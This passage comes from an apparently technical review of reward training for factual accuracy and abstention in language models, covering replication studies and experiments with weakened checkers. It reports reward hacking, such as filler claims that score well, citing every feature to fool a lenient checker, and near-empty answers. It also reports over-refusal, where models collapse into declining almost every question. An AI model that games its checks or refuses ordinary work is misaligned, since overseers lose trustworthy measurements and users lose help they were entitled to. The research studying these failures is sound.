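| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with the binary reward, TruthRL produced 7.8 fewer correct answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. About one in five of the additional refusals therefore replaced a correct answer, well below the 50% at which declining stops being worthwhile. Qwen2.5-7B without search results lost more correct answers, falling from 28.6% to 18.6%, a drop of more than a third, though its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 12.9%.

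An assistant trained this way would be much more useful for testing suggestions. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the TruthRL model declined to answer 84.5% of the questions, while the model trained with the binary reward gave wrong answers to nearly all of them. In the earlier calculation, $d$ would rise from about 0 to 0.85.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining, which shifts the threshold. These are the results on CRAG:

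| Reward for declining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

From the second row to the third, correct answers fall by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6 points. The model would have answered about 63% of the newly declined questions correctly, which is consistent with a threshold that moved from 50% to 75%. From the first row to the second, it would have answered only 13% of the newly declined questions correctly, below the 25% to 50% expected under the rule.

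Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 because it gives the highest truthfulness score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. But this score, like the reward itself, is appropriate only if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. If a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the three scores would be −23.0, −1.6 and 3.1, and a reward of 0.5 would be best. A shop would therefore have to decide how much harm an invented return policy does before choosing the reward.

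The checker also affects the threshold. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based check, the model being trained declined almost every question and gave almost no correct answers. A strict check probably rejects many correct answers because of their wording. If a model is correct 70% of the time and the checker accepts 60% of its correct answers, its answers are rewarded only 42% of the time, so with a threshold of 50% it does better to decline.

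### KnowRL: fewer errors, few answers to lose

KnowRL applies GRPO to models that write out their reasoning. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into single facts and checks them against a knowledge base. KnowRL then adds the share of supported facts, between 0 and 1, to the answer reward in the table of thresholds. It also adds 1 for a correct format and subtracts 1 for an incorrect one.

The fact reward can change the threshold for answering. If the reasoning before an answer gets a fact score of $s$ and the reasoning before a refusal gets $s_a$, answering has the higher expected reward when $p > (2+s_a-s)/3$. If half the facts before an answer are supported and the reasoning before a refusal contains no facts, the threshold falls from 67% to 50%.

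Ren and colleagues tested two models on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult short questions. After training, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen gave 173 wrong answers, down from 234, and refused 122 questions, up from 61. Its correct answers stayed at five, but it had almost none to lose. On a Chinese version of the test, correct answers rose from 18 to 20 for the DeepSeek model and fell from 27 to 22 for the other model, Skywork.

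After training, the DeepSeek model still attempted 178 SimpleQA questions and got 2.8% of them right. A model that followed the rule would have declined nearly all of them. When Ren and colleagues repeated the test with five random samples per question, the share of wrong answers fell by 14 percentage points instead of 20.

Most of the improvement on SimpleQA came from the answer reward. Without the fact reward, 60.7% of answers were wrong, compared with 57.7% for the full method. On the Chinese test, adding the fact reward raised the share of wrong answers from 41.0% to 58.3% and the share of correct ones from 4.0% to 6.7%, which would be expected if the fact reward lowers the threshold. Ren and colleagues also changed the reward for declining from 1 to −1, which lowers the answer term's threshold to zero. Refusals then rose early in training and fell back, and the final model gave wrong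 answers to 78.7% of SimpleQA questions.

### When saying nothing is always safe

With a reward of 1 for any text without errors, as in Binary RAR, only the KL penalty and an early end to training keep the model answering. The KL penalty preserves less than one might expect. Suppose training can change how often the model answers a question but not how often its answer is correct. The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty then gives

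$$\frac{P(\text{answer})}{P(\text{decline})}=\frac{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{answer})}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{decline})}\;e^{-(1-p)/\beta}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.003 and the original model answers nine times out of ten. If its answer is 99% likely to be free of errors, the ideal policy answers 24% of the time. At 95%, it practically never answers. If the model can learn to avoid the error itself, it doesn't need to decline. Stopping training early also reduces declining, because the model takes time to reach the ideal policy.

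Wang and colleagues used this kind of reward for long answers and removed the KL penalty. An answer earned 1 if the evidence supported every claim in it and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 if it gave little information. Their evaluation counts a refusal as correct because it contains no claims. If the training reward did the same, a refusal with the full deduction earned 0.8, so a detailed answer was worth attempting only if there was at least an 80% chance that the evidence supported every claim.

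Qwen3-4B's share of entirely correct answers on biographies rose from 5.0% to 44.2%. Human reviewers found that the trained model declined about 30% of these questions, so most of the answers counted as entirely correct were refusals. The average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0.

For short answers, the same project used the 10% threshold and included some deliberately unanswerable problems in training. On TriviaQA, which supplied part of the training data, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% while its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%.

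Wang and colleagues also trained a model on prompts, only half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know". When they removed the instruction at test time, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. An assistant used to test suggestions should therefore run with the same instructions as in the live product. Otherwise it may decline during training and invent answers for shoppers, or the reverse.

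### Why models decline too much

A small reward for declining can make a search agent decline almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that require several Wikipedia searches, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When they started reinforcement learning without earlier fine-tuning and gave a reward of 0.05 for declining, the agent declined 99.9% of the questions. With no reward for declining, it answered 49.3% correctly.

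GRPO's normalisation helps explain this. If the agent declines once in a group of 16 and its other 15 answers are wrong, the refusal gets the same advantage a correct answer would have received in its place. A reward of 0.05 therefore works like a reward of 1 whenever the group contains no correct answer, which is most common before the agent learns to search. Zhang and colleagues had also removed the KL penalty.

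Fine-tuning on 5,000 successful searches first made the agent less fragile. Zhang and colleagues then introduced a reward for declining that depends on the question:

$$r_a = 1-p^{\gamma}$$

Here $p$ is the share of attempts that an earlier version of the agent got right, with a minimum of 0.05. A smaller $\gamma$ encourages answering. At $\gamma=0.2$, declining earns 0.13 on a question the agent gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. The reward also falls when the agent declines more often than expected across a batch, and rises when it declines less often.

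| Reward for declining, after fine-tuning | Correct | Declined | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Adaptive, $\gamma=0.2$ | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| Adaptive, $\gamma=0.5$ | 48.4% | 30.6% | 69.9% |

The adaptive reward with $\gamma=0.2$ lowered the share of correct answers by 2.3 points and cut wrong answers from about 44% to 28%. It was clearly better than a fixed reward of 0.2, which lowered correct answers by 6.4 points and had slightly lower precision. At a precision of about 70%, the adaptive reward's advantage nearly disappeared.

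Apart from the batch adjustment, the formula applies the same threshold to every question. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining when $p > 1-p^{0.2}$, which is true above about 25%. Compared with a fixed reward that has the same threshold, the formula changes only the size of the incentive. On a question the agent gets right half the time, the expected reward for answering is 0.37 higher than for declining, instead of 0.25. *TIAR* (2026) proposes a similar change to TruthRL, a reward of $1-2p$ for declining. This keeps the threshold at 50% and doubles the difference in expected reward between answering and declining on both sides of it.

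Refusals can also spread from hard questions to easy ones. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions in which answering everything lost more reward than it earned. Within ten training steps, the model's typical probability of answering easy questions, which it got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer, fell from 1.000 to below 0.01. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, that probability stayed at 1.000.

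The KL penalty did not stop the collapse. If the model answers with probability $a$, the gradients of the reward and the KL penalty for that choice both contain the factor $a(1-a)$. The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times, so both gradients are small once the model has almost stopped answering, and it has little to bring it back. A larger, seven-billion-parameter model recovered, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

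Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided this outcome because its training questions were easier on average. That is plausible for the version with search results, where the untrained Llama model gave slightly more correct answers than wrong ones on CRAG (48.8% and 43.5%).

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the threshold on school mathematics with a model that was correct on 70.1% of the training problems it answered. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for declining, the model should decline under the rule once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 2.3. At a penalty of about 2.9 the model kept answering, possibly because training improved its accuracy. At about 8.9, which corresponds to a threshold of 90%, it answered at most 3% of the test problems. A model with an average accuracy of 70% surely solves some problems more than nine times in ten,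 so it was not applying the rule to each problem separately.

To avoid the collapse, Che and colleagues have the model answer every question in training and separately report how likely its answer is to be correct. Developers apply the threshold only when the model is in use. This raised accuracy from 43% to 69% in the researchers' small model. Stating a threshold in the prompt seems to be a poor substitute. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a stated threshold of 10%.

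### A list with fewer than three suggestions

A suggestion model can decline too, by leaving a place in the list empty. QualEQS and the Cici model can't do this, since both must write exactly three questions. If a conversation leaves room for only one good follow-up question, the model must fill the other two places with worse ones.

People may prefer the shorter list. In *Searchers Seeking* (2014), a study of a search tool that offered spelling corrections and related searches, participants said the tool should offer fewer. The display was cluttered, so this is only weak evidence about three short questions below a chat reply.

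Allowing shorter lists would require a different reward. Suppose the model has three candidates whose chances of being sound are 90%, 60% and 20%, and each sound suggestion earns 1.

| Suggestions shown | Average of those shown | Sum | Sum, with 0.3 for each empty place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best one | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Best two | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| All three | 0.57 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

Rewarding the average, as QualEQS does, would teach the model to show only its safest suggestion. Rewarding the sum would teach it to fill every place, because even a poor candidate might be sound. Giving a reward of 0.3 for each empty place applies the abstention rule to each suggestion, so the model shows a candidate only if its chance of being sound is above 30%. A shop could choose this number by leaving places empty at random in a live test and measuring whether shoppers use the remaining suggestions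 more or come back more often.

Rewarding a model for declining could lead to a collapse like the search agents'. In a conversation where every suggestion in the group fails, a list with one empty place would get a high advantage even if the empty place earns very little, and the model could start leaving places empty in conversations with plenty of good questions. It may be safer to keep training the model to write three suggestions, have it estimate how likely each one is to be sound, and hide those below a threshold. The shop could then change the threshold without retraining, for example by raising it while the assistant's connection to the stock database is down.

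## Whether the gains survive independent tests

Almost every gain reported so far comes from the team that designed the method. Each team chose its own base model, test questions, checker and metric, so the 23-point rise in precision with the Meta reward can't be compared with any figure for KnowRL. No independent comparison of suggestion models seems to exist. The best evidence comes instead from models that answer questions or explain decisions.

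In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt KnowRL, the Meta method and three other training methods. FLAME fine-tunes a model partly on its own answers to factual questions, then applies DPO to pairs of answers ranked by factual precision. FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad and trains on those labels without pairing them. FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question, adds the estimate to the prompt, and trains the model with PPO.

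### Each method in its original setting

Amatya and colleagues first followed each paper as closely as they could, using the same type of base model, data and score. They had to improvise in places, for example because FLAME's developers had not released their code or reward models.

| Method | What the table compares | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Lead in biography precision over standard training | 5.6 | 2.6 |
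| FLAME | Win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained | Change in F1 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy on SimpleQA | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
| Meta method | Biography precision | 25.9 to 47.1 | 35.8 to 36.9 |
| FAITH, without its retrieval step | Gain in precision from PPO | 1.2 | 0.3 |

None of the five reproduced in full. The rebuilt version of FLAME kept about half of the original's lead in factuality, but it did not support the claim that made FLAME attractive, that factual training doesn't reduce helpfulness. The substitute reward models or a newer judge may be partly responsible.

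FactAlign gave the most encouraging result, though the table doesn't show it. Amatya and colleagues compared the developers' released model with its base model on 190 prompts. Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 per answer, and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. The F1 score rose by 2.7 points (p = 0.0003), and by 3.1 when the checker searched Wikipedia instead of the web. But when Amatya and colleagues trained a smaller model with the same method and left out a mixture of general preference data, its score fell. They conclude that the published gain depends on that data.

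### Nine correct answers, then two

In the KnowRL row, the released model's accuracy rose even more than the paper reported, but the result looks less like a success in the counts calculated from the published percentages for 500 SimpleQA questions.

| | Original model | Released KnowRL model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong | 440 | 33 |
| Refused | 51 | 465 |
| Accuracy without refusals | 9 of 449, or 2.0% | 2 of 35, or 5.7% |

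The accuracy score counts only the questions the model answered, so it nearly tripled even though the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. One more lucky guess would have added almost three points. Refusing more often has some value, since a model that knows so few of the answers should refuse most of the questions. But a reader who saw only the accuracy would think the model had learned facts.

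In the current version of the paper by Ren and colleagues, the trained model refuses 41% of SimpleQA questions, not 93%, so the two results probably come from different models or test settings. The paper also reports an F1 score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones. F1 rose from 1.86 to 2.09 although the number of correct answers didn't change, so it has a weaker form of the same problem.

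The rebuilt training runs were fragile too. With the released settings, which use ten times the paper's learning rate, the model ended up refusing 98% to 100% of the training questions. Runs with the paper's learning rate but without the initial fine-tuning also collapsed into refusing. Only the combination of fine-tuning and the lower rate kept refusals near 0.2%. KnowRL's two-thirds threshold for answering favours such refusals on hard questions.

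### All five on one model

To compare the methods fairly, Amatya and colleagues then used each one to train adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adapters are small sets of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. The tests covered short questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, about 490 biographies, and about 250 instructions that call for facts (Alpaca-Fact). GPT-4o graded the short answers, and VeriScore checked the claims in the long ones.

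| Training | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA declined | TruthfulQA correct | Biography precision | Supported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 35.1 | 12.0 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 33.8 | 10.6 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 34.3 | 11.7 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 28.1 | 11.3 |
| Meta method | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 34.2 | 10.1 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.4 | 0.4 |

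No method was significantly better than the untrained model on the short questions, and two did much worse on TruthfulQA. On SimpleQA, the Meta method increased the share of correct answers, but the share of wrong answers rose from 15% to 53% because the model attempted many more questions. FAITH never declined to answer and got 95% of the questions wrong.

FAITH has the highest biography precision in the table, but it typically wrote one to three words per biography. Its precision is significantly higher than the untrained model's once irrelevant claims are removed, but only because it wrote so little that could be wrong.

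The only other significant gain came from the Meta method. With irrelevant claims removed, its F1 score on biographies was 1.7 points higher than the untrained model's. The recall part of this score used a target of 20 supported claims. With a target of 23, the median when the team includes its final Meta run, the gain is no longer significant.

### What the rewards paid for

When Amatya and colleagues asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, a model trained with the Meta method replied that it had no information about him. It then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named three famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 for factual precision. A request for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin produced an account of the Shaolin Temple, and that answer scored 0.84. A genuine biography with a third of its claims supported scores about 0.33, and the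 relevance term can add at most 0.1.

Filler claims of this kind appeared in 36% of the Meta method's biographies. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, but their data don't show that the model learned to add filler. Among the methods that wrote full-length answers, the share ranged from 36% to 46%, so the Meta method had the lowest. Removing irrelevant claims reduced its supported claims by 1.1 per biography, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. The average reward also rose only slightly during the short original-setting run, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. The reward clearly favours filler, though, and longer training might well produce more of it.

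FAITH gives one-word answers because its fine-tuning examples are short answers to quiz questions. Fine-tuning on them cut the average biography from 274 words to 3 before PPO began. The reward model could have discouraged this, but in its training data a prediction is labeled correct if the reference answer contains it, so a fragment such as "Wesley" can pass when the reference is "John Wesley".

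KnowRL has the opposite problem with long answers. Its biographies grew from 27.6 to 29.8 claims, and precision fell by 7 points. Only the verdict on the final answer guided training, because the model never produced the tags that the format reward requires, and the fact check looks up Wikipedia pages by title, which an open-ended request doesn't supply.

Amatya and colleagues also scored every model's output with every method's reward. Only two models, FactAlign's and Meta's, scored highest on the reward they were trained on, and Meta's did so only because every other model failed that reward's format check. FLAME scored lower than the untrained model on its own reward. Any team can easily run this check. If a trained model doesn't score higher on its own reward, the training hasn't worked yet, and testing the model's factuality reveals little about the reward.

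### How far the measurement moves

The results depend much more on how answers are scored than on which method is used. In each row below, the answers stay the same and only the scoring changes.

| Change in the scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove irrelevant claims, biographies | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points |
| Remove irrelevant claims, Alpaca-Fact | Precision falls by 11 to 15 points |
| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article, not the web | Precision falls by about 20 points |
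| Skip answers that contain no claims | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 10.1 to 78.1 |
| Raise the recall target from 5 claims to 29 | The untrained model's F1 on biographies falls from 44.2 to 33.1 |

The first three rows leave out FAITH, whose answers are too short to compare. The Meta method is significantly more precise than the untrained model when Wikipedia is the source of evidence, but slightly less precise when web search is. Wikipedia supports only about two fifths of the claims that web search supports, so many claims that fail the Wikipedia check are merely absent from the article.

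Even the same test can give different results when repeated. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

Two of the researchers then labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic verdicts. Among the claims they agreed on, the evidence supported 97% of those VeriScore had accepted, but also 35% of those it had rejected. If these rates applied to all the biographies, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to a true precision of about 57%, and VeriScore would be rejecting two in five supported claims. These estimates are rough because the sample wasn't representative and the two researchers agreed on only 78% of the claims.

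The relevance filter has a similar bias. Of the claims it kept, 99% were relevant, but so were 45% of those it removed. The losses of 4 to 15 points therefore overstate how much of the text was filler.

In training, these wrong rejections would add to VeriScore's bias towards facts that are easy to find. A shop that checks premises against its own catalogue should have far fewer such errors, but it would still need people to read some of the rejected suggestions to check that it does.

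### The case for the original methods

These results are weaker evidence against the Meta method than they first appear. Chen and colleagues trained all the model's weights for about 3,700 steps. Amatya and colleagues trained only an adapter in their original-setting run and stopped after 400 steps. They acknowledge that this result shows only what the method achieves with a tenth of the training budget. They also kept the published learning rate, although adapters usually need a higher one than full training, so their model may have learned even less than the number of steps would suggest.

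Another result suggests that the rewards had little chance to work. Four of the five methods begin with a separate fine-tuning stage, and Amatya and colleagues tested the models after that stage, before any later training. The reinforcement learning or preference training that followed never changed accuracy on the short questions by more than 0.7 percentage points. The Meta method's score on TruthfulQA had already dropped before training with its reward began. Amatya and colleagues think that fine-tuning sets the length and format of answers and leaves little for later training to change. It is just as plausible that the later training ran for too few steps to have much effect.

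Each method also had only one training run on the common model, so nobody knows how much a second run would differ. The base model already declined 81% of SimpleQA questions, which left less room for improvement from methods that teach caution. Failing to find a significant gain doesn't show that the gain is zero.

Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five groups about the discrepancies, but only the FAITH group had replied when the study appeared. That group supplied the training data for a missing retrieval step and confirmed that FAITH's Llama-3 settings were lost. The other four groups don't seem to have published a response. The Meta paper's latest revision, from July 2026, predates the study. In that revision, Chen and colleagues note that they trained and tested the model with separate claim checkers, which they call partial evidence that it isn't just fitted to one judge, but both checkers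 give credit for filler.

The Meta team has released its code and training data, so anyone with enough processors can do a full-length rerun. No one has done so yet, and the 23-point gain is neither confirmed nor refuted.

### Training against weakened checkers

For the rebuilt methods, no one had the true score of each answer, so if a reward rises while a human rating falls, we can't tell whether the checker, the raters or the training is at fault. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task in which a program can compute the true score exactly.

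The task is to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent. Each case has ten features, such as the user's role and whether the data includes passwords. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so the program can try all of them and list every smallest set of features that settles a decision. An explanation has high precision if the features it cites belong to such sets, and high recall if it cites every feature in one set. The true score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for being too long or naming the wrong decision.

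Arunkumar and colleagues then weakened the checker in seven ways and trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against each version for 150 steps. They also scored every output with the exact checker but didn't use those scores in training. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731 on policies it hadn't seen.

The selection error was measured for each weakened checker. This is the chance that the checker prefers the worse of two texts, with a tie counted as half an error. A checker that guesses at random has a selection error of 0.5.

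| Checker used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Can't tell similar features apart | 0.036 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Language model as judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
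| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Rewards recall without precision | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | 0.667 and 0.639 |

Where there are two numbers, they come from two training runs.

The checker in the last row was the most damaging. It accepted any set of features that settled the decision, even if some were irrelevant, so the policy learned to cite nearly everything. In one late example, the policy cited eight features, three of which mattered. Its precision was 3/8, its recall was 1 and its true score was 0.55, but the weakened checker gave it a 1. On unseen policies, the checker's average score in one run was 0.940, while the true average was 0.667. The recall-only checker failed in the same way, since citing more features can never lower recall.

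This resembles the filler problem in long answers, except that the explanations didn't get longer. In one run, the number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6 while the word count fell from 68 to 58, so anyone monitoring only length would have missed the problem.

Checking only the decision caused a different failure. The model nearly always named the right decision, so every output in a group got the same reward, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

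The checker that missed a rule made large errors but did no measurable harm. Late in training it scored outputs 0.31 to 0.38 too low on average. It scored good and bad explanations too low alike, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which removes any error that all the group's outputs share. The language-model judge was harmless for the same reason, although that result comes from a single run. In a shop, a judge that is too harsh on every suggestion about phones would do little damage, because GRPO compares lists written for the same conversation. A catalogue that still lists a sold-out phone is more dangerous, since it can give the worse of two suggestions the higher score.

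### Overrating and underrating

Arunkumar and colleagues found that the damage, meaning the true score lost compared with exact training, roughly follows

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps in which the group's rewards differ. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for checkers that overrate outputs on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. In one run with the checker that padding fooled, $s$ was 0.209 and $u$ was 0.547, so the formula gives 0.207, and the measured damage was 0.204. For the run that checked only the decision, the formula predicts less than half of the damage.

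A plausible explanation for the gap between the constants is that when a checker overrates some behaviour, the policy learns to do more of it, whereas a checker that wrongly marks down good outputs mostly wastes training steps.

The exact numbers shouldn't be carried over to other systems, because the researchers' own replication didn't reproduce them. With different software, two model families and several other changes, the checker fooled by padding did damage in all ten runs, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven. But the damage was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. The team tested whether adapter size, numerical precision or longer training explained the difference, and none did. Overrating was still the more harmful error, with constants of 0.565 and 0.175.

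The policy's ability also mattered. Phi-3.5-mini, a weaker model, showed no clear damage at first (0.017), but after more fine-tuning it lost 0.087 under the same checker. Testing a checker on a small, early model can therefore miss a weakness that a better model will exploit.

Arunkumar and colleagues advise developers to prefer a checker that underrates over one that overrates, if they must choose. This advice has limits because their models always had to write an explanation, whereas many assistants can decline. When the TruthRL team used an overly strict check, their model declined almost every question. A single checker can also err in both directions. VeriScore, for example, rejects many supported claims but accepts filler. The important question is whether a checker overrates something that the policy can easily produce more of.

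The selection error is useful because a developer can measure it before any training. For suggestions, the developer could write sets of questions of known quality, such as a sound one, a catch-all, one with a false premise and one that the assistant can't answer. The checker then scores them, and the developer counts how often it scores the worse of two questions higher. The sets should include questions that look impressive but are useless, because random bad examples won't reveal what a policy might learn to exploit.

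### Tests that separate real gains from hacked ones

The policy's outputs change during training, and the reward model can become less accurate on them, so the trained policy needs to be tested separately even if the reward model was checked beforehand.

A different checker is the easiest independent test to add because it can score existing outputs, and it can change the results substantially. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested methods that adjust a model's word choices as it writes, including a small trained adapter, but not reward training. On the same 100 TruthfulQA answers, the adapter was 1 point better than the unmodified model according to one judge, 3 points worse when that judge had a different prompt, and 21 points worse according to a judge from another company. Large effects hold up better when the checker changes.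 When Amatya and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the grader, up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels changed, but the Meta method's drop only shrank from 18.5 points to 17.2. For suggestions, the second checker should also use different evidence, such as the result of running the assistant instead of a judge's opinion.

Human ratings can reveal errors that all the automatic checkers share. For example, Hosking and Riedel's raters marked down questions that scored well on both rewards. Raters should not know which suggestions the checker passed. Having two people label the same items shows how much of the disagreement with the checker is disagreement between people.

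Counts of supported and unsupported claims show why precision changed. The released FactAlign model made more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones, which is hard to achieve by a trick. FAITH raised its precision while making 0.4 supported claims per biography. A combined score can hide this kind of problem even when it includes precision. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real security policies, the model that had learned to cite everything got the highest overall score, 0.779, with a recall of 0.965 and nearly the lowest precision. A list of three suggestions has no such claims to count, but a team can measure how often the same suggestion appears across unrelated conversations. If that rate rises during training, the model is probably falling back on generic suggestions.

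Evaluations should report the abstention rate with every accuracy figure, and give correct, wrong and declined answers as shares of all questions. One method in Sun's study has a setting for how strongly it alters the text. Turning it up raised the share of truthful answers from 84% to 93% but cut the share of informative ones from 76% to 42%. The share that were both fell from 66% to 40%. Evaluations should report the same measures for a suggestion model that may leave places empty and for the assistant that answers its suggestions.

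Testing on unseen topics shows whether the model learned a skill or just the training material. Sun's adapter gained 7.5 points after training on data that overlapped with the test, but lost 2.0 points on the full test after training on another dataset. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the adapter lost 1.5 points in a separate experiment with the same amount of overlap. The size of the test also changed. A shop could similarly leave whole product categories out of training and test on those, since new conversations about familiar phones would be too easy.

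Even with these tests, researchers need a large sample and a simple baseline to judge a small gain. In Sun's study, asking the Llama model to reason before answering raised its score from 61.1% to 73.0%, more than any trained adapter achieved, although the same prompt didn't help a Qwen model on that test. Having the Llama model criticise and revise its own answers seemed to add 12 points on 100 questions, but only 3.1 on all 817. Sun calculates that 817 questions are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 4.8 points. For 500 questions, the same calculation gives about 6 points.
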